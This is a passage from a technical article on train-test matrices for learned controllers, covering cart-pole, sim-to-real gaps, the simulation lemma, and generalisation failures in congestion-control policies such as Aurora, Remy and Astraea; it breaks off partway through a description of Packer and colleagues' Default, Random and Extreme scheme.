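# Train-test matrices for learned controllers: finding failures to generalise across simulated and real environments

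## Controllers, environments and the train-test matrix

A train-test matrix is a table for checking whether a learned controller still works when its environment changes. A controller, usually called a "policy" in machine learning, is a rule that turns observations into actions, such as joint readings into motor commands on a robot, or queue lengths into green lights at a junction. Engineers have long written such rules by hand. A learned controller instead comes from data or trial and error in a particular environment, and it is not guaranteed to work in a slightly different one. The matrix has one row for each training environment and one column for each test environment, and each cell holds the average score for that pairing.

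In this literature, "environment", "score" and especially "generalise" have more than one meaning, so a train-test matrix is easy to misread unless these terms are defined.

### A cart, a pole and a score

The usual toy problem is cart-pole. A cart runs along a frictionless track with a pole hinged on top, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page specifies a standard software version. At every time step the controller receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It must then push the cart left or right, always with the same force. An episode, meaning one attempt, ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. Each step earns a reward of 1, so the maximum total is 500.

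The general vocabulary maps onto this directly:

- The **state** is a full description of the system at one moment. In cart-pole the four numbers are the state. On a real robot the controller usually receives something poorer, such as a camera image or noisy sensor readings, and this poorer signal is the **observation**.
- The **action** is whatever the controller may do at each step.
- The **transition dynamics**, written T(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ when the system is in state s and the controller takes action a. For cart-pole this is just physics: gravity, the masses, the pole's length, the force of the push.
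- The **reward** is a number that arrives at each step, and the **return** is the total over an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (at most 1) sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum.

Adding a rule for drawing the start state gives a Markov decision process. In cart-pole, each of the four numbers in the start state is drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An environment is the Markov decision process together with the observations, so changing the reward or the start states makes a new environment, as changing gravity does.

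A controller's score in an environment is its expected return, estimated in practice by averaging over many episodes. The score depends on how the reward is defined. The Farama version of CartPole, for example, has an optional setting that gives a reward of 0 for each ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the pole falls. With the same physics and the same pushes, a flawless episode scores 0 under this setting and 500 under the default. Scores from different environments therefore need a common scale before they can be compared.

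Reinforcement learning and imitation learning are the two main ways to get a controller without writing it by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in the environment and adjusts the controller to make actions that led to high returns more likely. No teacher supplies the right action, so the program has to explore, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes can be costly or unsafe on a physical robot. In imitation learning, the controller is learned from recordings of an expert doing the task. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) allows the expert to be one or more proficient agents, human or not. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a function from the situations the expert faced to the actions the expert took.

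Both methods involve randomness. A neural network starts from random weights, and reinforcement learning adds random exploration and random start states. A seed is the number that initialises the random-number generator, so reusing a seed repeats the same draws. Running the same method in the same environment with different training seeds produces different controllers, which may behave differently. Test episodes have their own seeds, which determine things like the cart's starting position.

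### Families of environments

Making the pole slightly longer changes the dynamics but not the four observations or two actions, so it creates a new environment closely related to the old one. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built a family of cart-poles this way by varying three numbers. Push force, normally 10, could range from 5 to 15; pole length, normally 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.75; and pole mass, normally 0.1, from 0.05 to 0.5. Each combination of the three values is a separate environment.

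The formal name for such a family is a contextual Markov decision process. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, defined it as a set of contexts C, a shared set of states S, a shared set of actions A, and a function M that assigns to each context c an ordinary Markov decision process with its own transition probabilities, rewards and start states. Their motivating case was a website whose visitors differ in age or device, traits that affect how a visitor behaves but don't change during a visit. Context normally stays fixed for a whole episode, while state changes from step to step. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of friction in a robot's joint, which may increase gradually over months of poor maintenance but is effectively constant over one short task.

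Context can be discrete as well as continuous. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses a small grid world of four rooms in which the context includes the positions of the doorways. Moving a doorway changes which routes exist, and there is no obvious scale for measuring the difference between layouts. Traffic control has both kinds of context, since traffic flow varies continuously and the number of lanes does not. Context can also change only the reward and leave the dynamics alone, as when the goal in an empty grid moves from the agent's left to its right.

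Requiring a shared action set restricts which controllers and environments can be paired. A controller with two outputs cannot drive a robot with three motors, so that pairing has no score unless someone builds an adapter, and the test then measures the adapter as well as the controller.

Designers also have to decide whether the controller receives the context as an input. A controller that gets the pole's length along with the four usual numbers can adjust its pushes to suit. Without that input, it needs either one rule that works for every length or a way to infer the length from how the pole moves. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats both arrangements as legitimate, but notes that a simulator can supply context that will be missing on real hardware.

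Their survey also distinguishes two meanings of "seed" that can be confused. In Procgen, a benchmark of computer-generated video games, a seed determines the layout of each level, so the seed is the context. Changing the seed of a training run produces another controller for the same environment.

Zero-shot transfer means running a controller in an environment other than the one it was trained in, with no further training. Kirk and colleagues define this strictly, allowing neither training in the test environment nor data from it. A controller with memory may still change its behaviour during an episode in response to what has happened so far, because it already had that ability when training stopped. The restriction is useful even though engineers can often fine-tune a controller after deployment, because the controller has to behave tolerably before any fine-tuning has happened. Where safety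 rules require an expensive audit, each later update may also mean paying for the audit again.

### The grid and its notation

Number the environments, and let J(i,j) stand for the average score in environment j of controllers trained in environment i. Written out:

J(i,j) = average over training seeds s of R(π(i,s), j)

Here π(i,s) is the controller trained in environment i with seed s, and R(π, j) is the expected return of controller π in environment j. The cell is therefore an average over both test episodes (inside R) and training runs. It describes what a training method tends to produce in environment i, and a single controller may behave differently.

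This notation is close to that of Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), who write J(π_x, x′) for a controller trained in context x and tested in context x′ in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*. Packer and colleagues used three versions of each environment: one with fixed default parameters (D), one that redrew the parameters at random at every reset (R), and one with more extreme values (E). They named each combination with two letters, so that DR meant training on D and testing on R, and the nine combinations made a three-by-three grid. The same arrangement of rows, columns and diagonal appears outside control in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), a paper on agents that work with text and images, under the name "transfer matrix".

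The smallest useful grid is two by two. In this example, environment A is the standard cart-pole, and B is the same cart with a different push force. The score is the fraction of the 500 steps that the controller completes. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Tested in A | Tested in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained in A** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| **Trained in B** | 0.15 | 0.94 |

The diagonal cells are the home scores, measured in the environment where the controllers were trained. Controllers trained in A last 475 steps on average there (J(A,A) = 0.95), so training in A works. Training in B also works (J(B,B) = 0.94), so B is not too hard for this training method.

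The other two cells show how controllers perform when moved to the other environment. A controller trained on the standard cart and installed unchanged on the cart with the other motor scores J(A,B) = 0.70, which means it lasts about 350 steps on average before it fails. The reverse move gives J(B,A) = 0.15, with the pole falling after about 75 steps. A's difficulty cannot explain this low score, because A's native controllers (the ones trained there) last 475 steps. The transfer loss, which is the shortfall against the native controller, is 0.80 from B to A but only 0.24 from A to B.

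The two controllers look equally good on the diagonal alone. If an engineer is unsure which motor the next cart will have, the full grid gives a clear reason to choose the controller trained in A.

Filling the grid takes less work than its size suggests. With n environments there are n² cells but only n sets of training runs, because the controllers trained in one environment are used for a whole row. Cho and colleagues' method relies on zero-shot testing taking much less effort than training. This is usually true in simulation, but much less so when a column represents a physical robot.

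### Three tests that all go by "generalisation"

People use quite different tests to judge whether a controller "generalises", and a good result on one may be weak evidence of how the controller would do on the others. Kirk and colleagues classify these tests by how the test environments relate to the training environments.

A test on *new episodes in the same environment* uses the cart, pole and motor from training and changes only the random start state. A controller can fail even this test, for instance by working from some starting positions and not others. Passing it shows only that the controller copes with the ordinary randomness of that environment.

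*New environments from the same distribution.* If training draws pole lengths at random between 0.25 and 0.75, the test draws new lengths from the same range, most of which never came up in training. Procgen's standard procedure is a version of this, training on 200 fixed levels and testing on the full range of levels the generator can make. Packer and colleagues call this kind of test interpolation.

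*Environments outside the distribution.* After the same training, the test uses a pole of length 1.0, or changes the motor's strength, which was fixed in training. Both tests require the controller to extrapolate, and moving from a simulator to a real machine generally does too.

When every row and column stands for one fixed environment, the diagonal covers only new episodes in the same environment. The generalisation gap, as the survey defines it, is the score on the training environments minus the score on the test environments, so it is zero by definition on the diagonal, where the two are identical. The other two tests need cells off the diagonal.

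A row can stand for a range of environments instead of a single one. In the grid that Packer and colleagues used, the cell RR is on the diagonal, but its test episodes use freshly drawn forces, lengths and masses. This diagonal cell therefore tests interpolation, and its average over the whole range could hide poor performance in one part of it. Splitting the range into several fixed environments, each with its own column, would show where performance is poor. To read a grid, one has to know whether a label such as "R" names a single environment or a distribution over environments.

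Whether a test environment is "outside the distribution" depends on the training environments. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) keeps its test settings constant while widening the range of training settings, so the same test can start wholly outside the training range and end wholly inside it. For example, a pole of length 1.0 is outside the range for a controller trained only on lengths up to 0.75, but inside it if training went up to 1.5. This is a good reason for the score to have two indices, i and j.

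### Simulators and the sim-to-real gap

Most environments in these grids are simulated. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical reasons. A simulated robot can fall repeatedly without damage or injury, simulations can run faster than real time, and modern simulators can run thousands of copies at once on graphics processors. Simulated experiments are also repeatable in a way that physical ones never quite are, which matters when comparing one cell with another.

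Every simulator is an approximation. Simulators typically treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid, when real ones bend and vibrate under load. They simplify contact, so an object that a gripper holds firmly in simulation may slip in reality. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and leaves the motors with less torque than the controller's commands require. Even where the equations are right, someone has to supply values for parameters such as friction and inertia, which can be hard to measure and can drift with wear. Training makes these errors more serious, because a method that searches for high returns may find a controller whose success depends on one of them.

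Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two gaps that often go by the same name. The *reality gap* is the difference between the environments themselves, including their dynamics and sensors. The *performance gap* is the difference in one controller's expected return between the two environments, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. From here on, "sim-to-real gap" means the performance gap, since it can be seen in a pair of scores. One gap can be large while the other is small. A robust controller can transfer well from a crude simulator, and a controller that relies on one wrong detail can fail in reality even if its simulator was otherwise very accurate. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore consider an exact replica of reality neither achievable nor necessary.

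Kirk and colleagues treat simulation and reality as contexts within a single family, so the real system can be added to the existing matrix as another column. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between J(sim, sim) and J(sim, real), two cells in the same row. A transfer loss compares cells in the same column, so calculating it for the real system also requires J(real, real), the score of a controller trained on the physical machine. That training brings the expense and risk that simulators are meant to avoid.

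## Why a score from the training environment hides brittleness

The score from the training environment is the easiest cell of the train-test matrix to fill, because that environment is already running when training ends. The score averages performance over the situations the controller encounters there, which are the same situations training has adjusted it to handle well. Training doesn't directly constrain what the controller does in states it never encounters, or where its usual actions lead once the dynamics change. Two controllers can therefore get the same score in the training environment, even the maximum, and perform differently in another. Neural networks make this worse, but the effect already appears in a system small enough to work out by hand.

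### A worked example with one number for a state

Let x be an error that the controller should bring to zero, such as how far a balancing robot leans from upright. Left alone, the error grows by 20% at every time step. The controller chooses an action u, and a motor of strength b turns it into a correction:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + b·u(t)

The three environments differ only in the motor, with b = 0.5, 1 or 2. Every episode starts at x = 1. The cost is the sum of x² over all steps, with no penalty for pushing hard, so lower is better. (With a reward of −x² per step, the return is minus the cost.)

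If b is known, the best controller removes the whole error in one step by making 1.2x + b·u = 0, so u = −(1.2/b)x. The gain, 1.2/b, is 2.4 for the weakest motor, 1.2 for the middle one and 0.6 for the strongest. On the motor it was designed for, each controller takes x from 1 to 0 and keeps it there. The cost is 1, the lowest possible, and comes entirely from the starting state.

On a different motor the cancellation is no longer exact. Putting the controller for b_train into a system with b_test gives

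x(t+1) = f·x(t), where f = 1.2(1 − b_test/b_train)

The error is now multiplied by f at every step, and the cost is 1 + f² + f⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − f²) when |f| is below 1. Otherwise the error never shrinks and the cost grows without limit.

| Cost (lower is better) | Tested at b = 0.5 | Tested at b = 1 | Tested at b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained at b = 0.5** (gain 2.4) | 1 | diverges | diverges |
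| **Trained at b = 1** (gain 1.2) | 1.56 | 1 | diverges |
| **Trained at b = 2** (gain 0.6) | 5.26 | 1.56 | 1 |

The diagonal does not show any of this. Plotting each controller's run in its own training environment would not show it either, because all three controllers produce the same sequence of states there: 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on.

Every failure lies above the diagonal, where the test motor is stronger than the training motor. The controller with gain 2.4 pushes hard because it was trained on a weak motor. On the b = 1 motor, each push has twice the intended effect, so the error goes from 1 to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73. The error grows by 20% per step, as it would with no controller, but its sign alternates. On the b = 2 motor, f is −3.6, which is far worse than using no controller. Below the diagonal, the controller with gain 0.6 pushes too gently for the weakest motor, so 90% of the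 error remains after each step. The error still shrinks, but slowly, and the cost is 5.26.

The limits follow from the condition |f| < 1. Dividing |1.2(1 − b_test/b_train)| < 1 by 1.2 gives |1 − b_test/b_train| < 0.83, so b_test/b_train must lie between 0.17 and 1.83. The new motor can therefore be nearly six times weaker than the training motor, but only about 1.8 times stronger. This overshoot is one of several causes of asymmetric transfer.

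A compromise gain can limit the worst cost across the three motors. With a gain k, the error is multiplied by 1.2 − b·k at each step. The worst cost is smallest when the factors for the weakest and strongest motors are equal in size and opposite in sign, so 1.2 − 0.5k = −(1.2 − 2k), which gives k = 0.96. The factors are then 0.72, 0.24 and −0.72, and the costs are 2.08, 1.06 and 2.08. On each motor, this controller does worse than the one tuned for that motor, so an engineer who compared scores in only one environment would reject it. But its worst cost is 2.08, compared with 5.26 for the gain of 0.6, and the worst costs of the other two gains are unbounded. It is therefore the better choice when the engineer doesn't know which motor the controller will drive.

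### States that training never visits

All the controllers above follow a straight-line rule, so their action at x = 1 determines their action at every other x. A neural network doesn't have to follow a straight line.

In the b = 1 environment, with every episode again starting at x = 1, a controller that does well visits only x = 1 and x = 0. Training therefore determines only two actions, −1.2 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0. The straight rule u = −1.2x and the curved rule u = −1.2x² both take these actions, so their training runs are identical, with a cost of exactly 1, and the score can't show which rule will transfer. On the weaker motor, b = 0.5, both rules take the same first action and arrive at x = 0.6, a state neither met in training. From there the straight rule continues to 0.36 and 0.22 and finishes with a cost of 1.56. The curved rule goes to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.42 and eventually settles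 at one third, where its push exactly offsets the 20% growth, so its cost keeps growing without limit.

Testing from varied start states would have revealed the curved rule's failure in its training environment. When it starts at x = 0.5 on the motor it was trained on, it settles at one sixth instead of zero. But varied start states only reveal failures in the part of the state space they cover.

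*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts states into three groups. On-policy states are those a controller regularly reaches when it follows its own policy from the training start. Off-policy states are those that another controller could reach from that start but this one does not. Unreachable states are valid, but no controller can reach them from that start. An ordinary test in the training environment covers only on-policy states, and Witty and colleagues call success there "repetition", the weakest of their forms of generalisation.

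They used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which a player earns points for travelling along each line segment of a grid for the first time. They trained agents from a fixed start position on an editable version of the game, then filled in one segment before play began. This left the agent, if anything, slightly closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. They had not searched for a damaging change, as an adversarial attack would.

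An evaluator can test a controller in off-policy states without changing the environment, by forcing a few random actions or letting a person or another agent play the first part of an episode, then handing over control. Testing it in unreachable states requires a change to the environment, which adds a column to the train-test matrix.

### The simulation lemma

An exact formula connects the change in dynamics to the states a controller visits. Take one controller π and two environments, A and B, with the same rewards, start states and discount factor γ (below 1) but different dynamics. Let V_A(s) be the return that π goes on to collect in A from state s. Then

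R(π, A) − R(π, B) = γ/(1 − γ) × average of [V_A(next state under A) − V_A(next state under B)]

The average is over the state-action pairs that π visits in B, where step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so earlier steps count more. If the dynamics are random, each term in the bracket is an expected value. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018) prove this as the "telescoping lemma" in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*.

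To prove this, suppose the controller runs in B for the first t steps and in A from then on. With t = 0 this is a run in A, and as t grows it turns into a run in B. Delaying the switch by one step changes a single transition, which changes the return by the bracketed difference, discounted for how late the transition happens. Adding up these changes over all t gives the whole gap in return between the two environments.

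We can check this with the motor example. Let π be the controller with gain 1.2, A its training environment (b = 1) and B the weaker motor (b = 0.5). In A the error vanishes after one step from any state, so V_A(x) = −x². In B the controller visits 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on. From each visited x, the next state would be 0 in A but is 0.6x in B, so V_A of the next state differs by 0.36x². As γ approaches 1, the weighted average and the factor in front of it combine into a plain sum, 0.36 × (1 + 0.36 + 0.36² + …) ≈ 0.56, which matches the gap between the costs 1.56 and 1 in the table.

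This is usually called the simulation lemma, although the name covers two results. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses it for an exact equality of this kind. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use it for an upper limit on the gap, which they trace to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. Calculating the limit requires less information than calculating the equality. Let p be the largest share of next-state probability that differs between the two environments in any state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both environments, the gap is at most γp/(1 − γ)².

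*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives such a limit by taking the sum of one-step differences and replacing each with the largest value it could have. This discards the information about whether the difference matters. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If a fraction p = 0.01 of the probability moves at each step, the classic limit on the gap is 99, so it rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr prove a tighter limit, 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which is about 50 here. They also construct a case that reaches this limit, which shows that no general limit in terms of p can be lower.

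That case has two states, and the system never leaves the one it starts in. The first gives a reward of 1 per step and the second gives nothing. If the dynamics change so that the first state leaks into the second with probability 1% per step, the return from the first state falls from 100 to about 50. If the leak instead leads to a third state that also gives 1 per step forever, the dynamics have changed by the same amount but the return is still 100. The return is also unaffected if the leak is in a state the controller never enters. So the same 1% change can halve the return or leave it unchanged, depending on where the leak leads and whether the controller enters the leaking state. The exact formula includes both of these factors, which p leaves out.

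The limit is even less useful for physical simulators. Many are deterministic, so each state and action has exactly one next state, and changing a friction coefficient in the sixth decimal place moves all of the probability to a slightly different next state. Then p = 1, as it would be if the environments had nothing in common. Luo and colleagues give an alternative based on the distance between the two next states, but it assumes that nearby states have similar values, which they call a strong assumption. The assumption fails in cart-pole at 12 degrees, where a pole just past that angle ends the episode but one just short of it might still recover.

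This also matters for methods that try to correct for a change in dynamics. In *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents mainly in one grid world for use in another with a different layout. An earlier method, DARC, lowers the reward for moves that would probably turn out differently in the target layout. Its agent stayed stuck in a room because DARC penalised the moves it needed to get out. Those moves led to different states in the two layouts, but the states were about equally good. Xu and colleagues instead kept training experience whenever the two outcomes had similar value, and their agent reached the goal.

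The lemma concerns one controller in two environments, whereas a transfer loss compares two controllers in one environment. Lobel and Parr connect the two: if each controller is optimal in its own environment, the transfer loss is at most the sum of the two controllers' performance gaps between the environments. That sum is the same in both directions of transfer. In the motor example, the transfer loss is 0.56 from b = 2 to b = 1 but unlimited from b = 1 to b = 2. Any measure of the distance between two environments that ignores direction must give both transfers the same value.

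### Congestion controllers that tied at home

Aurora, a neural network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet, shows the same problem at a realistic scale. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, and sending too fast overflows the buffers along the route, so packets arrive late or not at all. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained it in a simulation with one sender and one link. At regular intervals, Aurora raises or lowers its sending rate based on three statistics: whether delay is rising, how delay compares with the lowest seen so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. The reward goes up with throughput and down with delay and packet loss.

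In the first tests outside the training range, Jay and colleagues reported that a controller trained on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second made almost full use of links up to 128. But it performed poorly at a delay of 1 millisecond, where the test system added processing noise that was missing from the simulation. The controller probably did well on fast links largely because Jay and colleagues deliberately chose input statistics that do not depend on a link's absolute speed, so a link twenty times faster can produce inputs similar to those in training.

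Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, changed a condition that the controllers could detect from their inputs. They trained more than 100 Aurora controllers in the original kind of environment, varying only the random seed, and kept 16 that earned a high average reward there over 40,000 episodes. The new test used a link with a small buffer and raised the initial sending rate from 0.3–1.5 times the link's capacity, the range used in training, to 2–8 times, so each episode began with heavy packet loss.

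Nine of the 16 controllers fell below the pass mark, an average reward of 99. Ranking the controllers more finely by their scores in the training environment would not have helped much to identify the failures. Controller 2, for example, scored higher than controller 4 in the training environment but lower under congestion, where it was among the four worst. In a second batch, trained on episodes of 400 steps instead of 50, five of 16 failed. With so few controllers in each batch, the drop from nine failures to five is only weak evidence that longer episodes help.

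The same team repeated the exercise on two toy problems. In cart-pole, they moved the track sideways, so that positions ran from 2.4 to 10 (or −10 to −2.4) instead of −2.4 to 2.4, and started the cart near the middle. Gravity, the pole and the motor stayed the same, but 11 of the 16 controllers that had scored well on the original track did poorly. A controller that steers back towards position zero, which is harmless on the original track, would drive the cart off the edge of the new one. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, four of 16 controllers failed after the team changed the starting position, initial speed and goal position.

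*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar differences between seeds in a robot peg-insertion task. Some controllers learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it, which works in simulation but needs timing that is rarely achieved on real hardware. The solution was to train several seeds, add noise to their actions in simulation and keep the one that succeeded most often. Success rates under this noise correlated well with results on the real robot.

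In imitation learning, the equivalent of a score from the training environment is the error in predicting an expert's actions on recordings held back from training. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), four copies of the robot model SmolVLA, trained with different random seeds, differed by about 1% on this measure. On a real arm, they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten attempts. Chance would not easily explain the differences on the arm (p = 0.04), but a second type of model, ACT, showed no clear difference between seeds.

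### Using disagreement to find the weak controllers

Amir and colleagues also looked for a way to identify the poor Aurora controllers without measuring their reward under congestion. They started from the idea that good controllers behave alike, while each bad one goes wrong in its own way. If so, independently trained controllers should agree except where they are wrong.

The procedure begins with a range for each input, wide enough to cover the new conditions. For Aurora, the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged could be anything from 0.7 to 8. For each pair of controllers, a verification program finds the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in that range. It repeatedly checks whether any input makes the two differ by at least a given amount, and either finds such an input or proves that none exists. A controller's disagreement score is the average of these largest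 differences over all its pairings. The procedure removes the quarter of controllers with the highest scores, recalculates, and repeats until the remaining scores are similar.

On the 16 Aurora controllers, the verifier-based method removed all nine that failed under congestion, including the four worst early on. It also removed four of the seven good ones. It kept three controllers on cart-pole and five on Mountain Car, all of them good. Searching for disagreement with gradients or 1,000 random inputs instead of the verifier took less computation, but bad controllers sometimes survived. The full method took 24,000 queries for Aurora, some running for hours on networks with only two small hidden layers, so it would be hard to apply to a large robot model.

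The filter also needs enough good controllers to form a consensus. Amir and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car with groups of two good controllers and four bad ones. Picking at random from such a group gives a good controller 33% of the time. After filtering, this rose to between 54% and 63%, depending on the removal rule, but was still well short of the results on the original sets.

A more basic limitation is that controllers can agree and all be wrong. Agreement tests whether training has determined the action for a given input, and it can expose differences like the one between the straight and curved rules at x = 0.6, but it doesn't test whether the action still has the right effect. Suppose 16 training runs on the b = 1 motor all find the straight rule with gain 1.2. Their disagreement is zero for every input, so the filter removes none of them, and all 16 diverge on the b = 2 motor.

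## Choosing the environments and keeping everything else equal

A test on the b = 2 motor would expose the fault that all 16 controllers share, but only if the designer had included that motor in the grid. No grid can include every environment, because five properties with four values each already make 1,024, and each environment needs its own training runs. The designer therefore has to decide which properties to vary, how far and in what steps, and whether a row should stand for one environment or a range.

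### Which properties to vary

Most candidates belong to one of these groups:

- dynamics, such as a robot's mass or the speed of a network link
- noise, such as sensor error or random packet loss
- structure, such as the number of lanes at a junction or the layout of a network
- other agents in the same system, such as drivers or competing data senders
- the simulator, when two programs model the same system

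A one-row sweep screens a property with only one set of training runs. For example, a robot controller trained at the standard mass is tested at lighter and heavier masses. However, the sweep can't show whether transfer is worse in one direction than the other. In the motor example, the row for b = 1 correctly shows poor transfer to the stronger motor, but only testing a controller trained at b = 2 can show that the opposite move loses little performance. A sweep also can't separate poor transfer from a hard environment. If the robot falls over at twice the standard mass, its motors may be too weak for any controller to keep it upright.

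A better screen trains several controllers on different assumptions about one property and tests them all over a wide range. Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues (2014) did this for several network properties, one at a time, in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*. Their controllers came from Remy, a program that searches for rules linking signals such as packet timing to changes in sending rate. The search maximises log(throughput) − δ·log(delay), where δ sets how much delay matters. Most searches took up to a year of processor time, or about five days on an 80-core machine, so it mattered which properties they chose to vary.

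For link speed, Sivaraman and colleagues made four controllers for ranges centred on 32 megabits per second, from a twofold range (22 to 44) to a thousandfold one (1 to 1,000). On links of 22 to 44, the thousandfold controller came within 3% of the twofold controller's throughput, but its packets spent 46% longer waiting in queues. They called this weak evidence of a trade-off. Their score counts total delay, including the time packets spend travelling, so the longer queues raise the delay it counts by much less than 46%. If queueing rose from 10 to 14.6 milliseconds on top of a fixed 150, for example, total delay would rise by about 3%. The longer queues might matter more to an engineer running video calls over a short link, where travel time is a smaller part of the total delay.

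The number of senders sharing a link mattered much more. A controller designed for one or two senders failed with 100. Queues grew very long if the link had unlimited buffer space, and the link repeatedly dropped packets if the buffer was finite. The controller designed for 1 to 100 senders did well over most of that range but lost throughput when there were only a few. Taking spare capacity quickly improves throughput when there are few senders but overloads the link when many do it.

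Two controllers were each tested with and without competing traffic from TCP, the internet's standard family of sending rules, which gave a complete two-by-two grid. One controller had trained only alongside copies of itself, while the other had faced a competitor running a version of TCP half the time. When each controller shared the link only with copies of itself, the one trained without TCP had 55% less queueing delay and about the same throughput. Against TCP, it was crowded out, and the TCP-trained controller had 36% more throughput and 37% less queueing delay. Which controller is better therefore depends on what else is using the link.

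Training on the wrong network structure mattered less than one might expect. On a path with two bottlenecks, a controller trained on a model with only one had 17% less throughput than a controller trained on the correct layout. It still had 7.2 times the throughput of Cubic, the hand-written rule that Linux uses by default.

On this evidence, a congestion-control grid should have separate rows for the number of senders and the type of competing traffic, and could cover link speed with one broad row. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that better search programs or real networks might change the results. Their link-speed ranges also all share the same centre, so comparing them measures how much performance is lost by training on a wider range, but can't test whether controllers transfer more easily from slow links to fast ones than the reverse.

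### What recent tests add

Link speed and travel time stayed constant during each of those simulations. In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) changed both every ten seconds, drawing speeds from 1 to 100 megabits per second and round-trip times from 20 to 200 milliseconds. Cubic did best and Sage, a learned controller, did worst. Astraea, another learned controller, achieved less than half the best possible throughput. None of Astraea's training episodes had included such changes. Like Orca, a third learned controller, Astraea treats the shortest round-trip time so far as normal, so when the route gets longer, it slows down as if the network were congested.

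Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a second program to find bandwidth changes that would make a given controller perform worse, rather than choosing conditions by hand. The worst changes lowered the share of available bandwidth in use by 12 percentage points for Orca and 7 for Canopy, another learned controller, but by 17 to 30 points for four hand-written controllers. The most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues varied only bandwidth in these tests and kept the link's own delay at 10 milliseconds, so Orca's trouble with changing routes could not appear. The two studies also used different scores and traffic, so this explanation isn't certain. But leaving one property out of a grid could plausibly reverse the ranking of learned and hand-written controllers.

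Without limits, the automatic search switched the link between 1 and 96 megabits per second from one step to the next, which was unrealistic and trivially harmful. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the average change per step. Even with this cap, the search did not always find a controller's worst case. Cubic used 87% of the bandwidth under conditions aimed at Cubic, but only 76% under conditions aimed at Vegas, an older hand-written rule. Anyone adding such conditions to a grid should search against every controller and then test all the controllers on the whole collection. Otherwise the columns will be unfairly hard for whichever controller the search targeted.

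### Range, spacing and the width of a row

The range of environments should cover the conditions expected in use and go some way past them, since the edge of safe operation may lie outside the training range. Where that edge appears also depends on what is scored. Astraea was trained on round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds. When Mazilu and colleagues ran two Astraea senders at 160 to 200 milliseconds, the controller still used the link well but shared it less fairly, which throughput scores alone would not have shown.

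Equal steps suit wind direction, where steps of 18 degrees cover the circle evenly. For link speeds from 1 to 1,000, equal steps would put about 90% of the values above 100 and almost none below 10. Sivaraman and colleagues used equal ratios instead, which gives each tenfold range the same number of values. Equal ratios also suit the motor example, because the result there depends only on b_test/b_train.

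Steps can also be too coarse. Sivaraman and colleagues trained a controller at a round-trip time of 150 milliseconds and tested it at every whole number from 1 to 300. It did well from 50 to 250 but deteriorated sharply below 50. Testing only at 50, 150 and 250 would have missed this. Since simulated tests are quick to run, a grid can have many more columns than rows. The extra columns show where scores fall sharply, but their transfer loss can't be calculated without a native controller.

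Training on a slightly wider range would have avoided that collapse. A controller trained on 145 to 155 milliseconds instead of exactly 150 did about as well from 1 to 300 as one trained on 50 to 250. Wider training can reduce performance in some conditions, though. *TCP ex Machina* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2013), which introduced Remy, compared a controller made for exactly 15 megabits per second with one made for 4.7 to 47. The first was better very close to 15 but deteriorated quickly on either side, while the second worked across its whole tenfold range. A grid can include both single-environment rows, to test which environment transfers to which, and range rows, to test whether varied training removes the problem.

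### The Default, Random and Extreme scheme

The three-by-three grid of Packer and colleagues combines both kinds of row. D is the single default environment, while R and E are ranges. E lies on both sides of R: for a pendulum, R covers lengths from 0.75 to 1.25, and E covers 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5. Packer and colleagues picked these ranges by hand so that a controller trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. They applied the scheme to six simulated tasks and reduced the nine cells to three scores, all based on the percentage of episodes in which the controller reached a set goal:

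- Default is DD.
- Interpolation is RR.
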